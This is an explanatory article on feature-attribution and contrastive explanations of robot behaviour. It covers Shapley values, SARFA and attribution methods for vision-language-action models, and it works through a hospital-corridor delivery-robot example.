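# Contrastive and feature-attribution explanations of robot behaviour

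## What the two kinds of explanation are and which questions they answer

Feature attributions and contrastive explanations are two ways of explaining why a robot behaved as it did. A feature attribution gives each input to the robot's decision a score for how much it influenced what the robot did. A contrastive explanation gives the reason the robot did one thing rather than a particular other thing. Researchers have proposed both for debugging robots and for helping operators, the people who supervise, direct or work beside a robot and may have to step in.

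A delivery robot is travelling along a hospital corridor at one metre per second, and halfway along it slows to a crawl. A nurse is standing a few metres ahead on the right, and a linen trolley takes up the left side. The operator wants to know why the robot slowed down.

A feature attribution for this event is a list of scores, one for each input. The distance readings from the front right of the robot's laser scanner (its lidar) have high scores, those from the front left have somewhat lower ones, and those from behind have scores close to zero. A contrastive explanation is a sentence, such as "The robot slowed down rather than steering round the nurse because the trolley left too little room to pass." Both can be true of the same event. The operator learns from the scores which inputs mattered, and from the sentence why the robot didn't steer round the nurse, which seemed the obvious move.

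Many robots act on a policy, a rule that maps what the robot senses to what it does. The policy is often a neural network, and nobody can tell from its weights why the robot took an action. The policy's inputs are called features, such as a distance reading, the robot's own speed, or whether a person is present. The robot in *Immersive Explainability* (de Heuvel, Müller and colleagues, 2025) has a policy much like the corridor robot's. It takes 17 features, of which 15 are distances condensed from 360 laser rays and two give the position of the goal. It outputs a forward speed and a turning speed. An attribution method explains one output number at a time, and de Heuvel and colleagues chose to explain the forward speed. The scores for the turning speed at the same moment could look quite different.

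*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) separates three things that an attribution can explain: behaviour (what the robot does), outcomes (the results, such as the reward it collects) and predictions (estimates of those outcomes). In the corridor, the nurse's position may strongly influence the robot's speed, while the robot's estimate of its arrival time depends mostly on the distance to the ward. An operator therefore needs to know which of the three a set of scores explains. Beechey and colleagues argue that earlier work often left this unclear, which led to misleading or wrong explanations.

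Other robots rely on a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions or a path with the lowest cost. A motion planner looks for a trajectory from a start to a goal that avoids collisions, respects the limits of the joints and keeps a cost such as energy use low. In *Towards providing explanations for robot motion planning*, Brandão, Canal and colleagues take the typical question to be why the planner returned trajectory A rather than the trajectory B that the user expected. The answer may be that A has a lower cost, that B would hit a table, that the search ran out of time before it found B, or that the robot's arm is too short for B.

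In a contrastive explanation, the fact is what the robot did and the foil is the alternative someone compares it with. The explanation changes with the foil. If the operator expected the robot to keep its speed, the nurse's presence is a good answer. If the operator expected it to steer round her, her presence is a poor answer because it was equally a reason to steer. A good answer would cite the trolley instead. If the operator expected a full stop, the answer may be that she was still three metres away.

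### Contrastive and counterfactual questions

A contrastive question asks about something the robot did, compared with an alternative. A counterfactual question asks about something that did not happen, such as what the robot would have done if the nurse had not been there. Winikoff (2026) makes this distinction in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* for software agents that act on explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. The answer to a counterfactual question is a counterfactual statement, such as "the robot would have carried on at one metre per second".

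Writers on explainable AI often use "contrastive" and "counterfactual" interchangeably, as *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (2024) points out, partly because both involve imagining something that did not happen. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) separates them by what a person imagines. Someone looking for a cause imagines that the cause was absent and considers whether the effect would still have happened. Someone asking a contrastive question imagines a different effect. For a robot, a counterfactual question supposes a different situation, while a contrastive question supposes a different action, called the foil.

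Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) observe in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* that the distinction blurs when there are only two possible outcomes. If a robot can only go or wait, "why did it wait rather than go?" and "what would have made it go?" have nearly the same answer. But the corridor robot can slow down, stop, steer, reverse or call for help. A counterfactual that removes the nurse shows what would bring the robot back to full speed, but does not explain why it did not steer round her.

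The two questions still draw on much the same reasoning. To establish that the trolley made the difference, someone has to work out what the robot would have done without it. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (Marfil, Bustos and Bandera, 2026) sorts the questions people ask robots by Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie's "ladder of causation", whose rungs are seeing, doing and imagining. It puts "What am I doing?" and "What if I do X?" on the middle rung, and "Why did I do this instead of that?" and "What if I had acted differently?" on the top rung. A simulator or causal model that can answer one top-rung question can therefore often help answer the other.

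### Where the two ideas come from

The contrastive account comes from philosophers who wanted to know why people cite some causes and ignore others. Oxygen and a spark both cause a fire, but normally only the spark explains it. A farmer in India may blame a famine on drought, while a World Health Organization official blames the government's failure to stock food. Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, suggests that they are answering different questions. Drought may explain why there is a famine this year rather than in other years, and the lack of food reserves may explain why there is a famine in India rather than in other countries.

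Philosophers disagreed about what a good answer must contain. David Lewis proposed that it should cite a cause of the fact that would not have been a cause of the foil, had the foil occurred. He gave the example of his own trip in 1979, when he went to Monash University rather than Oxford because Monash had invited him. Lipton objected that if Oxford had invited Lewis too, the Monash invitation would still meet this condition, since it would not have caused a trip to Oxford, but it would no longer explain the choice. Lipton therefore required an actual difference, meaning a cause of the fact and the absence of a corresponding event for the foil. Under this requirement, the Monash invitation explains the choice only if Oxford did not invite Lewis.

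Lipton admitted that his condition is straightforward to apply only when there are two real cases to compare, such as two countries in the same year. When a field deflects a particle, there is no second particle that flies straight on. The corridor robot presents the same problem, because it slowed down and no other robot steered round the nurse at that moment. Explaining its behaviour therefore requires constructing the missing case, by rerunning the planner, by simulation or by reasoning over a model of the robot.

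Sometimes an operator asks about two cases that both happened, such as why the robot slowed down today when it went straight through yesterday. *Contrastive Explanation* (Miller, 2018) treats this as a separate type of question and gives it its own formal definition. For these questions, the robot's logs can supply both sides of the comparison.

The idea was used in AI long before these definitions, as users of MYCIN, a medical expert system from the 1970s, could ask why it had not taken some other step. It spread more widely with Miller's 2017 survey, which draws on more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. The survey's main finding is that people who ask why something happened want to know why it happened instead of something else. In Miller's view, the foil is useful because people tend to ask when something surprises them, so it shows what they expected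 and where their picture of the system is wrong. He adds that the answer can be short, since it only has to cover the difference between fact and foil.

Miller also argues that extracting causes and displaying them to a person is "causal attribution", which is only part of explaining. His example in the 2018 paper is a program that labels a picture as a crow. A good attribution would highlight the beak, feathers, wings, feet and colour. Most of that list is useless to someone who asks why the program chose crow instead of magpie, because a magpie has a beak and feathers too. Likewise, in the corridor example, high scores on the readings that picked up the nurse don't explain why the robot slowed down instead of steering round her.

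The philosophers Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber deny that all why-questions have a foil. They hold that some are about a plain fact, typically asked out of curiosity, and that the right answer to these is a fuller account of the causes. Dennis Temple argued that "why P rather than Q?" is just the ordinary question "why P and not Q?". Miller sides with Lipton's reply, which is that a full explanation of P and of the absence of Q would contain far more than the person wanted. If Van Bouwel and Weber are right, a broad list of influences may be more useful than one contrast to an operator who is just getting to know a robot.

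Feature attribution comes from technical work on programs that classify images. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, ranked the pixels of a picture by their influence on the score for one class, such as "dog". This ranking drawn over the picture is called a saliency map. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced a test in which researchers cover parts of an image and observe how the classifier's output changes. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, applied the approach to learned policies that play video games. They blurred one small patch of the screen at a time and measured how much the policy's output changed.

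These methods compare two inputs, the screen with the patch and the screen without it. They do not require an alternative action. Buçinca and colleagues call such explanations "unilateral" because they justify the system's choice without regard to what the person would have chosen.

### Which explanation answers which question

The table applies these definitions to the questions that an operator might ask in the corridor.

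| Operator's question | Feature attribution | Contrastive explanation |
|---|---|---|
| What influenced the robot when it slowed down? | Directly: a score for every input | Indirectly: only the causes that separate the fact from the foil |
| Why did it slow down rather than steer round the nurse? | Indirectly at best: inputs with high scores may favour both actions | Directly |
| Why did it slow down today but not yesterday? | Indirectly: the operator has to compare two sets of scores | Directly, with yesterday's run as the comparison |
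| What would have to change for it to keep its speed? | Indirectly: the scores point to inputs, without showing how far they must change | Indirectly: the deciding difference is a clue, but a counterfactual statement is the direct answer |
| What will it do next? | Indirectly: the operator has to infer it | Indirectly: the operator has to apply the stated reason to the new situation |
| What is it carrying, and can it open doors? | Not at all | Not at all |

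A direct answer to a contrastive question depends on the right foil, and people often leave the foil unstated. Many methods use the closest alternative inside the model, but Buçinca and colleagues object that this may not be what the person had in mind. Their system uses a separate model to predict what a person would have chosen and takes that as the foil. Winikoff's more cautious method reports all the reasons that apply to any of the possible foils. The operator is then more likely to find the relevant reason, but the answer is longer.

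The best evidence on what people ask robots is the dataset in *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues, 2025), which contains 1,893 questions for household robots from 100 online participants. Each participant watched four or five of 15 short videos, of robots folding clothes or putting groceries away, for example, and read two of seven written reports of a robot's chores. After each one, participants wrote what they would want to ask the robot and rated how important an answer was to them. One researcher sorted the questions into 12 categories and 70 subcategories. A second person relabelled a sample of 96 questions and agreed with the original label on 79% of them.

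The largest category of questions, at 21.4%, is about details of what the robot did, such as which ingredients went into a salad. Questions about the robot's abilities make up 12.6%, and requests for it to assess its own performance make up 10.7%. Why-questions come fourth, at 9.8%. In 28% of those, the participant named an alternative, for example by asking why the robot had picked an orange and not some other fruit. These contrastive questions number a little over fifty, less than 3% of the dataset. Another 77 are "what if" questions, and 29 are about what the robot will do next.

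So most of what these participants wanted to know lies in the bottom row of the table, even though the instructions asked for questions that would require the robot to explain itself. A good log or a list of abilities would serve them better than either kind of explanation. Participants also rated why-questions second-lowest of the twelve question types, with an average of 3.58 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 4.01 for questions about potential problems and how the robot would handle them.

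The low share of contrastive questions may understate how often people want contrastive explanations. People ask contrastive questions when something surprises them, and most of the clips, which average about 35 seconds, show a robot doing a chore without trouble. A supervisor whose robot has just done something odd would probably ask more of them. Wachowiak and colleagues also suppose, following the literature that Miller surveyed, that people expect a contrastive answer even when they name no alternative. This may be true, but the study did not ask participants what answer would have satisfied them.

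Participants also asked more about details of execution after written reports (36% of questions) than after videos (16%). Wachowiak and colleagues compare reading the reports to being a supervisor who returns when the job is over, and watching the videos to working alongside the robot. Participants with little experience of robots asked more about these details than experienced ones did (23.3% of their questions against 15.7%).

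Specialists ask different questions. In *How experts explain motion planner output*, Brandão, Canal and colleagues surveyed 29 people with at least a year's experience of motion planning. The questionnaire itself raised failures and unexpected movements, but the experts also wanted to know why a planner had taken so long and why it had not found a path that scored better on its objective. They mostly named the algorithm and its settings as the usual reasons for a bad result, but when asked which explanations would be useful, many mentioned the scene, such as how close an object was or how cluttered the room was.

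### What studies measure

An explanation can help with one task and be useless for another, so it matters what a study asks its participants to do. Some studies ask people to predict what the robot will do in a new situation. Others ask them to work out the robot's goal, or the policy it follows, from its behaviour. Others test whether people notice that a robot is biased or relies on the wrong features. Greydanus and colleagues, for example, trained game-playing programs on screens with added "hint" pixels that revealed an expert player's move, and examined whether non-experts could tell when a program was scoring well for the wrong reasons.

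Good supervision is another outcome, and the one closest to an operator's job. It covers whether the operator steps in when the robot is about to go wrong and leaves it alone otherwise, and how much effort this takes. It depends on calibrated trust, which is high when the robot is right and low when it is wrong. A study that finds only that trust rose has not measured calibration, because trust in a faulty robot should fall.

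Many studies instead measure whether people feel that they understand, which is easier. Winikoff collected participants' impressions by asking which explanations they preferred, how far they trusted the system, how well they thought they understood it and how confident they were that it was correct. De Heuvel and colleagues combined a questionnaire with a task in which 24 participants ranked five objects by their importance to the robot. The correct ranking came from the attribution scores themselves, so the task tests whether people can read the display. Someone could rank all five objects correctly and still be wrong about where the robot will go next.

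People can also find an explanation convincing when it is false. Miller notes that the person or system giving an explanation may be trying to persuade, and that a less likely explanation can be the more convincing one. An explanation's faithfulness is how closely it matches what drives the robot's decision, and questionnaires about trust or clarity cannot measure it. The problem has become more pressing now that language models put robots' explanations into words. Wachowiak and colleagues warn that a model without access to the robot's logs may make up an answer. In the corridor, that answer might be that the robot slowed down to let the nurse pass, when it had actually reacted to the trolley. The operator may find this answer satisfying and then expect the robot not to slow down for the next trolley.

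## How feature attributions are computed for a robot's controller

For attribution, a controller is a function that maps a list of numbers to a few other numbers. Let x₁ to xₙ be the inputs at one moment, such as lidar readings, and let f(x) be one of the outputs, such as the forward speed. An attribution method's scores apply only to that output at that moment, so an operator needs new scores to explain the same robot's output half a second later.

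The basic methods measure how steeply the controller's output changes with each input, remove an input and record the change in output, or average the effects of many such removals.

### Gradients

The gradient score of input i is the slope of the output with respect to that input:

gᵢ = ∂f(x) / ∂xᵢ

If the forward speed rises by 0.03 m/s when the front-right lidar reading grows by 0.1 m and nothing else changes, that reading has a score of 0.3 m/s per metre. The positive score means that more free space makes the robot go faster. Simonyan and colleagues ranked pixels this way, and the method also works for robots because lidar readings, like pixels, are numeric inputs to a network.

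Software for training neural networks computes all n slopes in a single backward pass, which works through the layers from the output to the inputs. This is fast enough for a robot to show new scores each time it chooses an action. But the backward pass needs the network's weights, so nobody can use the method on a controller whose supplier keeps them secret.

A slope describes only the effect of small changes to an input. Suppose a controller drives at 0.2 m/s whenever something is less than a metre away, and a nurse is standing half a metre in front of the robot. Moving her by a centimetre doesn't change the speed, so the distance reading gets a score of zero even though she is the reason the robot is slow. Yes-or-no inputs, such as whether a person is present, are always 0 or 1, so the slope describes a change, such as from 1 to 0.99, that never occurs. Slopes per metre and per degree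 are also on different scales, so some methods multiply each slope by the value of its input, which puts every score in the units of the output.

### Perturbation

A perturbation method replaces an input with a reference value and measures the change:

Δᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced by bᵢ)

The reference values b₁ to bₙ make up the baseline input, against which the method measures each feature's effect. Greydanus and colleagues, who worked on video games, used a blurred patch of screen as the replacement. The method only requires feeding altered inputs to the controller and reading the output, so it doesn't need the controller's weights. It takes n + 1 runs for n features.

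The choice of baseline for a robot is rarely obvious. A missing lidar reading could be represented by the sensor's maximum range, the average reading or a reading from another moment, and each gives a different score.

Removing one feature at a time also goes wrong when two features do the same job. Take a controller with two yes-or-no inputs, obstacle and person, that sets these speeds in metres per second:

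| | No person | Person |
|---|---|---|
| **No obstacle** | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| **Obstacle** | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The robot faces both an obstacle and a person, so it is moving at 0.2 m/s. Without the obstacle it would move at 0.4 m/s, so the obstacle's score is −0.2. The same calculation gives the person −0.2. The scores total −0.4, but the robot is 0.8 m/s slower than on a clear path, so half of the slowdown is attributed to neither feature. Adding each feature alone to a clear path gives −0.6 each, or −1.2 in total, which is more than the actual slowdown.

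### Shapley values

Shapley values resolve this by averaging. They come from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a payoff fairly among players. In attribution, the players are the features and the payoff is the controller's output. Let v(C) be the output when only the features in the set C are known. The features then join one at a time, in some order, and each gets credit for the change it makes on arrival. A feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

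φᵢ = Σ ( |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ) × ( v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) )

The sum runs over every set C that leaves out feature i. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in C come before i.

Two features can be added in two orders. If the obstacle is added first, it lowers the speed from 1.0 to 0.4, a change of −0.6, and the person then lowers it from 0.4 to 0.2, a change of −0.2. If the person is added first, the person's change is −0.6 and the obstacle's is −0.2. Each feature's score is the average of its two changes, (−0.6 − 0.2) / 2 = −0.4. The scores now sum to −0.8, the whole difference in speed between a clear path and the present situation.

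Matching the total is one of four axioms that Beechey and colleagues restate for robots and other learning agents. The other three require that features with identical effects get identical scores, that a feature with no effect gets zero, and that the scores for a weighted sum of two outputs equal the same weighted sum of each output's scores. Shapley proved that only his values satisfy all four.

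The axioms don't define v(C) when some features are unknown. The speed example avoids the issue because it lists all four speeds, but a real network needs a number in every input. The conditional approach averages the output over situations the robot meets in which the known features have their current values. The marginal approach fills the gaps with values from other moments, whether or not they fit the known features. With lidar, the marginal approach could put a one-ray hole in a solid wall, producing an input the policy has never received.

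The conditional approach avoids impossible scenes, but it can credit a feature that the controller ignores. Beechey and colleagues give the example of a car that follows the arrows on road signs and ignores the distances printed on them. It passes two junctions, one with a sign that points right and reads 10 miles, the other with a sign that points left and reads 2 miles. The conditional approach gives the arrow and the distance a score of 0.25 each for the right turn, because the distance alone is enough to identify the junction. If the calculation instead assumes that the car picks a side at random when it cannot see the arrow, the arrow gets 0.5 and the distance gets 0. Beechey and colleagues mostly use the conditional approach, but they stress that users must know which assumption was used to compute the scores.

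The other difficulty is the amount of computation, because the number of sets doubles with each added feature. The speed example has four sets. The policy studied by de Heuvel and colleagues has 17 inputs, which give 131,072 sets, and a controller with 182 inputs has about 6 × 10⁵⁴.

Practical tools therefore approximate the scores. The best known is Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP). Its Kernel SHAP version fits a weighted linear model to the outputs for a sample of feature sets, and works on any controller. Deep SHAP uses the structure of a neural network and needs access to its layers. Remman and Lekkas, in *Using Shapley Additive Explanations to Explain a Deep Reinforcement Learning Agent*, ran both on a 182-input controller for a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot. Deep SHAP produced 14.5 explanations per second and Kernel SHAP produced 0.44, or one every 2.3 seconds. In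 that time, a robot travelling at one metre per second would move more than two metres.

### Shapley values for reinforcement learning

Many robot policies come from reinforcement learning, in which the robot learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Beechey and colleagues apply Shapley values to such policies and define v(C) differently for each thing to be explained. For behaviour, v(C) is the probability of an action or, for a continuous output such as speed, the average action the policy would choose. For outcomes, it is the total reward the robot can expect if it acts on the features in C at this one moment and on full information everywhere else.

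A feature's influence on the car's action can differ from its effect on the expected reward. At the first junction, both turns lead to the destination by routes of equal length, so the car can expect a reward of 8 whichever way it goes. The arrow influences the turn but gets an outcome score of zero. At the second junction, a wrong turn takes the car off the map. The car can expect a reward of 9 if it sees the arrow and 4 if it guesses, so the arrow gets an outcome score of 5. A supervisor therefore has more reason to worry about a dirty camera at the second junction than at the first.

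Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, reduce the computation by training a second network that takes in a situation and outputs the Shapley values directly. Their method, FastSVERL, needs one pass through this network per explanation. On a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind small enough for exact calculation, with eight features and 53 states, the average squared error fell below 0.01. On versions with up to 36 features, training settled after roughly a million updates, but there were no exact values to check the results against.

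When Beechey and Şimşek trained the policy and the explaining network together, the explaining network's error jumped whenever the policy improved quickly, unless the explaining network received at least ten updates for each policy update. A robot that keeps learning during use could therefore display scores that describe an earlier version of its policy. The experiments covered only discrete actions, such as guesses in a game. Beechey and Şimşek expect the method to extend to continuous actions, but they regard continuous inputs as a harder problem because a robot's past experience covers so little of what it could sense.

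| Method | Access needed | Computation for one explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Network weights | One forward and one backward pass |
| Removing one feature at a time | Inputs and outputs, and a baseline input | n + 1 runs |
| Exact Shapley values | Inputs and outputs, and a way to fill in unknown features | 2ⁿ feature sets, each usually averaged over many situations |
| Kernel SHAP | The same as for exact values | A sample of feature sets (2.3 seconds on the TurtleBot3) |
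| Deep SHAP | The network's layers, and a way to fill in unknown features | 0.07 seconds on the TurtleBot3 |
| FastSVERL | The policy's outputs in many situations, to train a second network | One pass through the second network |

### From scores to a display

Operators rarely see raw attribution scores. The virtual-reality system that de Heuvel and colleagues built at the University of Bonn converts the scores into glowing outlines around objects, and each step of the conversion loses some information.

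Each of the policy's 15 lidar inputs is the shortest distance measured in a 24-degree sector. A sector is about 1.3 metres wide at a distance of three metres, so a nurse and the wheelchair beside her can merge into one number. The policy receives the same 15 numbers, so this pooling does not misrepresent it, but no explanation can be more detailed than those inputs.

The system explains only the robot's forward speed, because de Heuvel and colleagues judged that its interaction with the turning speed was too complex to convey to users. An object that made the robot swerve without slowing down may therefore get no outline.

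The system computes slopes for the two goal inputs but does not display them, and marks the goal with a green circle instead. The goal's scores were mostly close to zero, but viewers cannot tell when the goal did affect the speed.

The display drops the sign of each slope. A positive slope means that the robot speeds up when there is more space, and a negative slope means that it speeds up when something comes closer. Most slopes in the Bonn scenes were positive or near zero, so the sign seldom matters. But a supervisor would want to know about an obstacle that makes the robot accelerate, and the display shows it the same way as one that makes the robot brake.

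**Rescaling.** The system then stretches the 15 scores so that they run from 0 to 1:

gᵢ* = (|gᵢ| − min |g|) / (max |g| − min |g|)

The largest score at each moment becomes 1, however small it was. Slopes of 0.002, 0.001 and 0 produce the same display as slopes of 2, 1 and 0. The viewer can rank the objects in a scene but cannot tell whether any of them had much effect, or whether the robot is more sensitive now than it was a second ago.

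Each object takes the score of the ray that hits it, or the highest score if several rays do, and gets a white outline of proportional width. In the hospital corridor, suppose the two sectors that contain the nurse have slopes of 0.30 and 0.20, the trolley's sector has 0.15 and the sectors behind the robot have 0. After rescaling, these become 1, 0.67, 0.5 and 0, so the nurse gets a full-width outline and the trolley gets one half as wide. Because only the highest score counts, a long cabinet hit by one influential ray and four irrelevant ones would look as important as a small box hit by one equally influential ray.

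For the TurtleBot3, Remman and Lekkas instead computed scores for both outputs and kept the sign, colouring each lidar point red if it raised the output and blue if it lowered it. In one scene, the robot drives between two columns towards its goal. For the turning speed, where negative values mean a turn to the right, the left column is mostly blue and the right column mostly red. The points on each column therefore mostly turn the robot away from that column, as one would expect of a controller that avoids obstacles.

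The walls of the same room had large scores in no visible pattern, and the scores could change drastically from one time step to the next. Remman and Lekkas suspect that the policy had memorised the room, the only one it trained in, and was using distant walls to determine the robot's position. They did not test the policy in another room, and the approximation may have produced some of the noise. To make the display readable, they grouped neighbouring lidar points and showed each group's average score. They acknowledge that this averaging may hide some of what the policy does.

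### Attributing the difference between two actions

All of these scores explain an output without comparing it with an alternative. Many learned controllers contain, or are trained alongside, a network that estimates Q(s, a), the total reward the robot can expect if it takes action a in situation s. These estimates allow attribution to take other actions into account.

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) uses a chess position to show that earlier perturbation methods can highlight pieces irrelevant to the chosen move. In the position, the program Stockfish moves a bishop to trap the opponent's rook and queen. The earlier methods removed a piece and measured the change in the position's value, in the probabilities of all the moves, or in the value of the chosen move. They highlighted Stockfish's own queen, which has no part in the trap, because losing a queen makes every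 move worse. They also highlighted a pawn whose removal only makes a different move more attractive.

The method that Puri and colleagues propose, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), filters out both kinds of piece. It first converts the values of all the actions into shares that sum to 1, and measures how far the share of the chosen action â falls when a feature is removed, which turns situation s into s′:

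P(s, â) = exp Q(s, â) / Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â)

Removing the queen lowers all the values by a similar amount, so the shares barely move and Δp is small. The second part looks at the remaining actions. SARFA computes their shares among themselves, before and after the removal, and measures how much these differ with the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is zero when they are identical. It then combines the two parts:

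K = 1 / (1 + D)

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

The score S is a harmonic mean, so it is high only if both K and Δp are high. Removing the pawn reshuffles the other moves, which makes D large and K small.

SARFA needs only the value of each action in the original and altered situations, not the controller's weights. To check the scores, Puri and colleagues asked three strong players to mark the important pieces in 100 chess puzzles. SARFA's scores matched their choices better than those of earlier methods, and in a separate test its maps helped players solve puzzles. Agreement with experts tests whether the scores make sense to people, but a chess program's move may depend on other factors.

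SARFA compares the chosen action with all the others together. An operator who asks why the robot slowed down rather than steering round the nurse has one particular alternative in mind. The output to explain is then the gap between two values, Q(s, slow down) − Q(s, steer round). Suppose the corridor robot's estimates are as follows:

| Situation | Slow down | Steer round | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
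| Neither nurse nor trolley | 6 | 8 | −2 |
| Nurse only | 5 | 7 | −2 |
| Trolley only | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Both | 5 | 1 | 4 |

With the nurse and the trolley both present, slowing down is better than steering round by 4 points. If the output to explain is the value of slowing down, the nurse's Shapley value is −1 and the trolley's is 0. If the output is the value of steering round, they are −1 and −6. If it is the value of slowing down minus the value of steering round, they are 0 and 6. The nurse makes both actions worse by the same amount, so the trolley is the reason for choosing slowing down over steering round.

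No new method is necessary, because the axiom about weighted sums guarantees that the scores for a difference are the difference of the scores:

φᵢ(Q₁ − Q₂) = φᵢ(Q₁) − φᵢ(Q₂)

The same holds for gradients and for single removals. Subtracting the scores for one action from the scores for another gives a feature attribution that answers a contrastive question.

SARFA does nearly the same thing when there are only two actions. The share of the chosen action is then 1 / (1 + exp(−gap)), which depends only on the gap. With only one other action, D is always zero and K is always 1. In the corridor, removing the trolley cuts the share of slowing down from 0.98 to 0.12, which gives the trolley a SARFA score of 0.93. Removing the nurse leaves the share unchanged, so her score is zero. An older formula that uses only the value of the chosen action would highlight the nurse and not the trolley.

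The approach needs a reliable value for an action the robot did not take. A value network learns mainly from what the robot has tried, so its estimate for a manoeuvre the robot seldom attempts may be poor, and any error carries over into the scores. Some controllers output a speed and a turning rate without any values. TD3, the algorithm behind the Bonn policy, trains a value network alongside the policy, but a developer may not install it on the finished robot. The scores also need interpretation. A user can tell from a score of 6 for the trolley that it tipped the choice, but somebody has to add that the trolley left too little room to pass.

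### Vision-language-action models

Many newer robots run on vision-language-action models, large networks that take in camera images, a written instruction and the robot's joint positions, and output movements. The basic methods are harder to apply to these models because an image contains hundreds of patches instead of 15 sectors, and one run of the model often produces a sequence of movements.

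Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) use perturbation in *Embodied Interpretability*. They blur a random selection of image patches, run the model π0.5 on the blurred image, and record the squared difference between the new action and the original one. They repeat this for 100 random selections and score each patch by the average difference over the runs in which it was blurred. This took 5.18 seconds on their hardware, compared with 0.079 seconds for a single action, so they recommend it for checks after the event.

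Squaring the difference removes its direction, and the score combines all parts of the movement, so a patch that makes the gripper close and one that makes the arm swing left can get similar scores. Zhang and colleagues also warn that the method assumes a single sensible action. If a robot could grasp a mug equally well from the left or the right, blurring an irrelevant patch might switch its choice, and that patch would get a high score.

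Other researchers hide whole objects and check whether the robot can still do its task. According to *VLA-Trace* (2026), painting over the target object with background caused the largest average drop in performance for the models π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT. The older OpenVLA's performance dropped more when the robot's own body was removed from the image (69 points, against 48 for the target). Scores from one model are therefore a poor guide to what another relies on, even when the two do similar tasks.

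Gradients are faster, but they require a single number to differentiate, and these models output many. *GRAF-VLA* (Agrawal, Stefanidis and Iosifidis, 2026) examines a model that starts from random noise and refines it into 50 future movements over 32 steps. The method sums the squares of all the outputs at all the steps. One backward pass on this sum gives scores for the image patches, the words of the instruction and the robot's joint readings. For the patches and words, the method combines the gradients with attention weights, which the network uses to mix information from different parts of its input. When the robot had to turn a faucet clockwise, the highest-scoring word was "faucet" at first and "clockwise" once the arm was moving.

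The sum makes the calculation possible, but it measures only the overall size of the planned movement. The scores therefore cannot show why the arm went left, or which of the 50 movements an object affected. The maps also highlight image corners that have nothing to do with the task. Agrawal and colleagues believe these highlights are correct, because networks of this type are known to store information about the whole scene in unimportant patches, but an operator would have no way of knowing that.

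To test the scores, Agrawal and colleagues hid the top-ranked tenth of the image throughout each attempt at a task. On 50 simulated tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, the success rate fell to 19%, compared with 66% when they hid random patches and 35% when they ranked patches by attention alone. On a second benchmark, LIBERO, attention alone did better, reducing the success rate to 42%, compared with 60% for the new method. They also tuned the new method's settings but left the attention method's as published, which favoured the new method. The gain from adding gradients is therefore uncertain, although both rankings clearly beat chance.

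Gradients can also estimate what would happen if one signal inside a network were replaced by another, without making the replacement. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares these estimates with the results of real replacements. They matched closely for GR00T N1.7 but not for π0.5, especially in its early layers. Sun, Xing and colleagues (2026) studied models that steer robots along a described route. In *Do Navigation VLA Models Ground What They Are Told?*, they found that scores based on attention, gradients and the product of the two could disagree, and that a landmark's scores were barely related to the effect of editing it out of the image.

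The methods so far explain a single decision, but a robot's mistake may matter only much later. In *IMPACT-VLA*, Kim and Park (2026) therefore attribute the success of a whole task to the robot's inputs. They divide a successful run into phases wherever the robot's movements change markedly, and treat each type of input in each phase as one player in a Shapley calculation. The inputs are an outside camera, a wrist camera, the joint readings and the instruction. To remove a player, they replace that input with an average image, an average reading or an empty instruction during that phase. Then they rerun the task from the start in a simulator and record whether the robot succeeds.

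In 25 of 30 tasks, the most important input changed at least once between neighbouring phases. In tasks that differ in their goal, for example, the instruction mattered most early on, and the wrist camera and joint readings mattered more later. Kim and Park also ranked the same players by how much removing them changed the next action, as a single-moment method does. Removing the top players on that list lowered the success rate less than removing the top players on Kim and Park's own list. An input can therefore have a large immediate effect on the robot's movement but little effect on whether the robot completes the task.

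Kim and Park used 128 random orders of players per task instead of all of them. A task with five phases and four inputs still requires 2,688 simulated runs. The method also needs a simulator that can restart from the same position. It needs a successful run as well, so in its present form it cannot explain a task the robot has never completed.

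## Why attribution scores can mislead about what the robot would do

The controller from the earlier example slows down for obstacles and people. It drives at 1.0 m/s on a clear path, 0.4 m/s when it faces one obstacle or one person, and 0.2 m/s when it faces one of each, as it does now. If the person leaves, it will speed up to 0.4 m/s. An operator could easily expect 0.6 m/s instead, by taking the person's Shapley value of −0.4 to mean that she is slowing the robot by 0.4 m/s.

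The score is correct, but it averages two effects. The person slows the robot by 0.6 m/s when the path is otherwise clear and by 0.2 m/s when an obstacle is already there. Because the obstacle will stay in place, only the 0.2 m/s effect matters to the operator.

The error also appears when the slowdown is split into parts. The person alone slows the robot by 0.6, and so does the obstacle alone. Together they slow it by only 0.8, so their joint effect is +0.4. Shapley values split a joint effect equally among the features involved, as *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) points out, so the person's score is −0.6 + 0.2 = −0.4. But when the person leaves, the whole joint effect disappears, not just half of it, so the robot speeds up by only 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

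The score can't be corrected afterwards, because it doesn't contain the missing information. Let s be the speed when only one of the two hazards is present. The person's score is then

½ × [(s − 1.0) + (0.2 − s)] = −0.4

The s cancels out, and s is the speed that the operator is trying to predict. Four quite different controllers therefore get identical scores:

| Controller | Speed with one hazard | Score of each feature | Gain in speed when the person leaves |
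|---|---|---|---|
| Slows fully for either hazard | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0 |
| The controller in the example | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| Adds up the effects of the hazards | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
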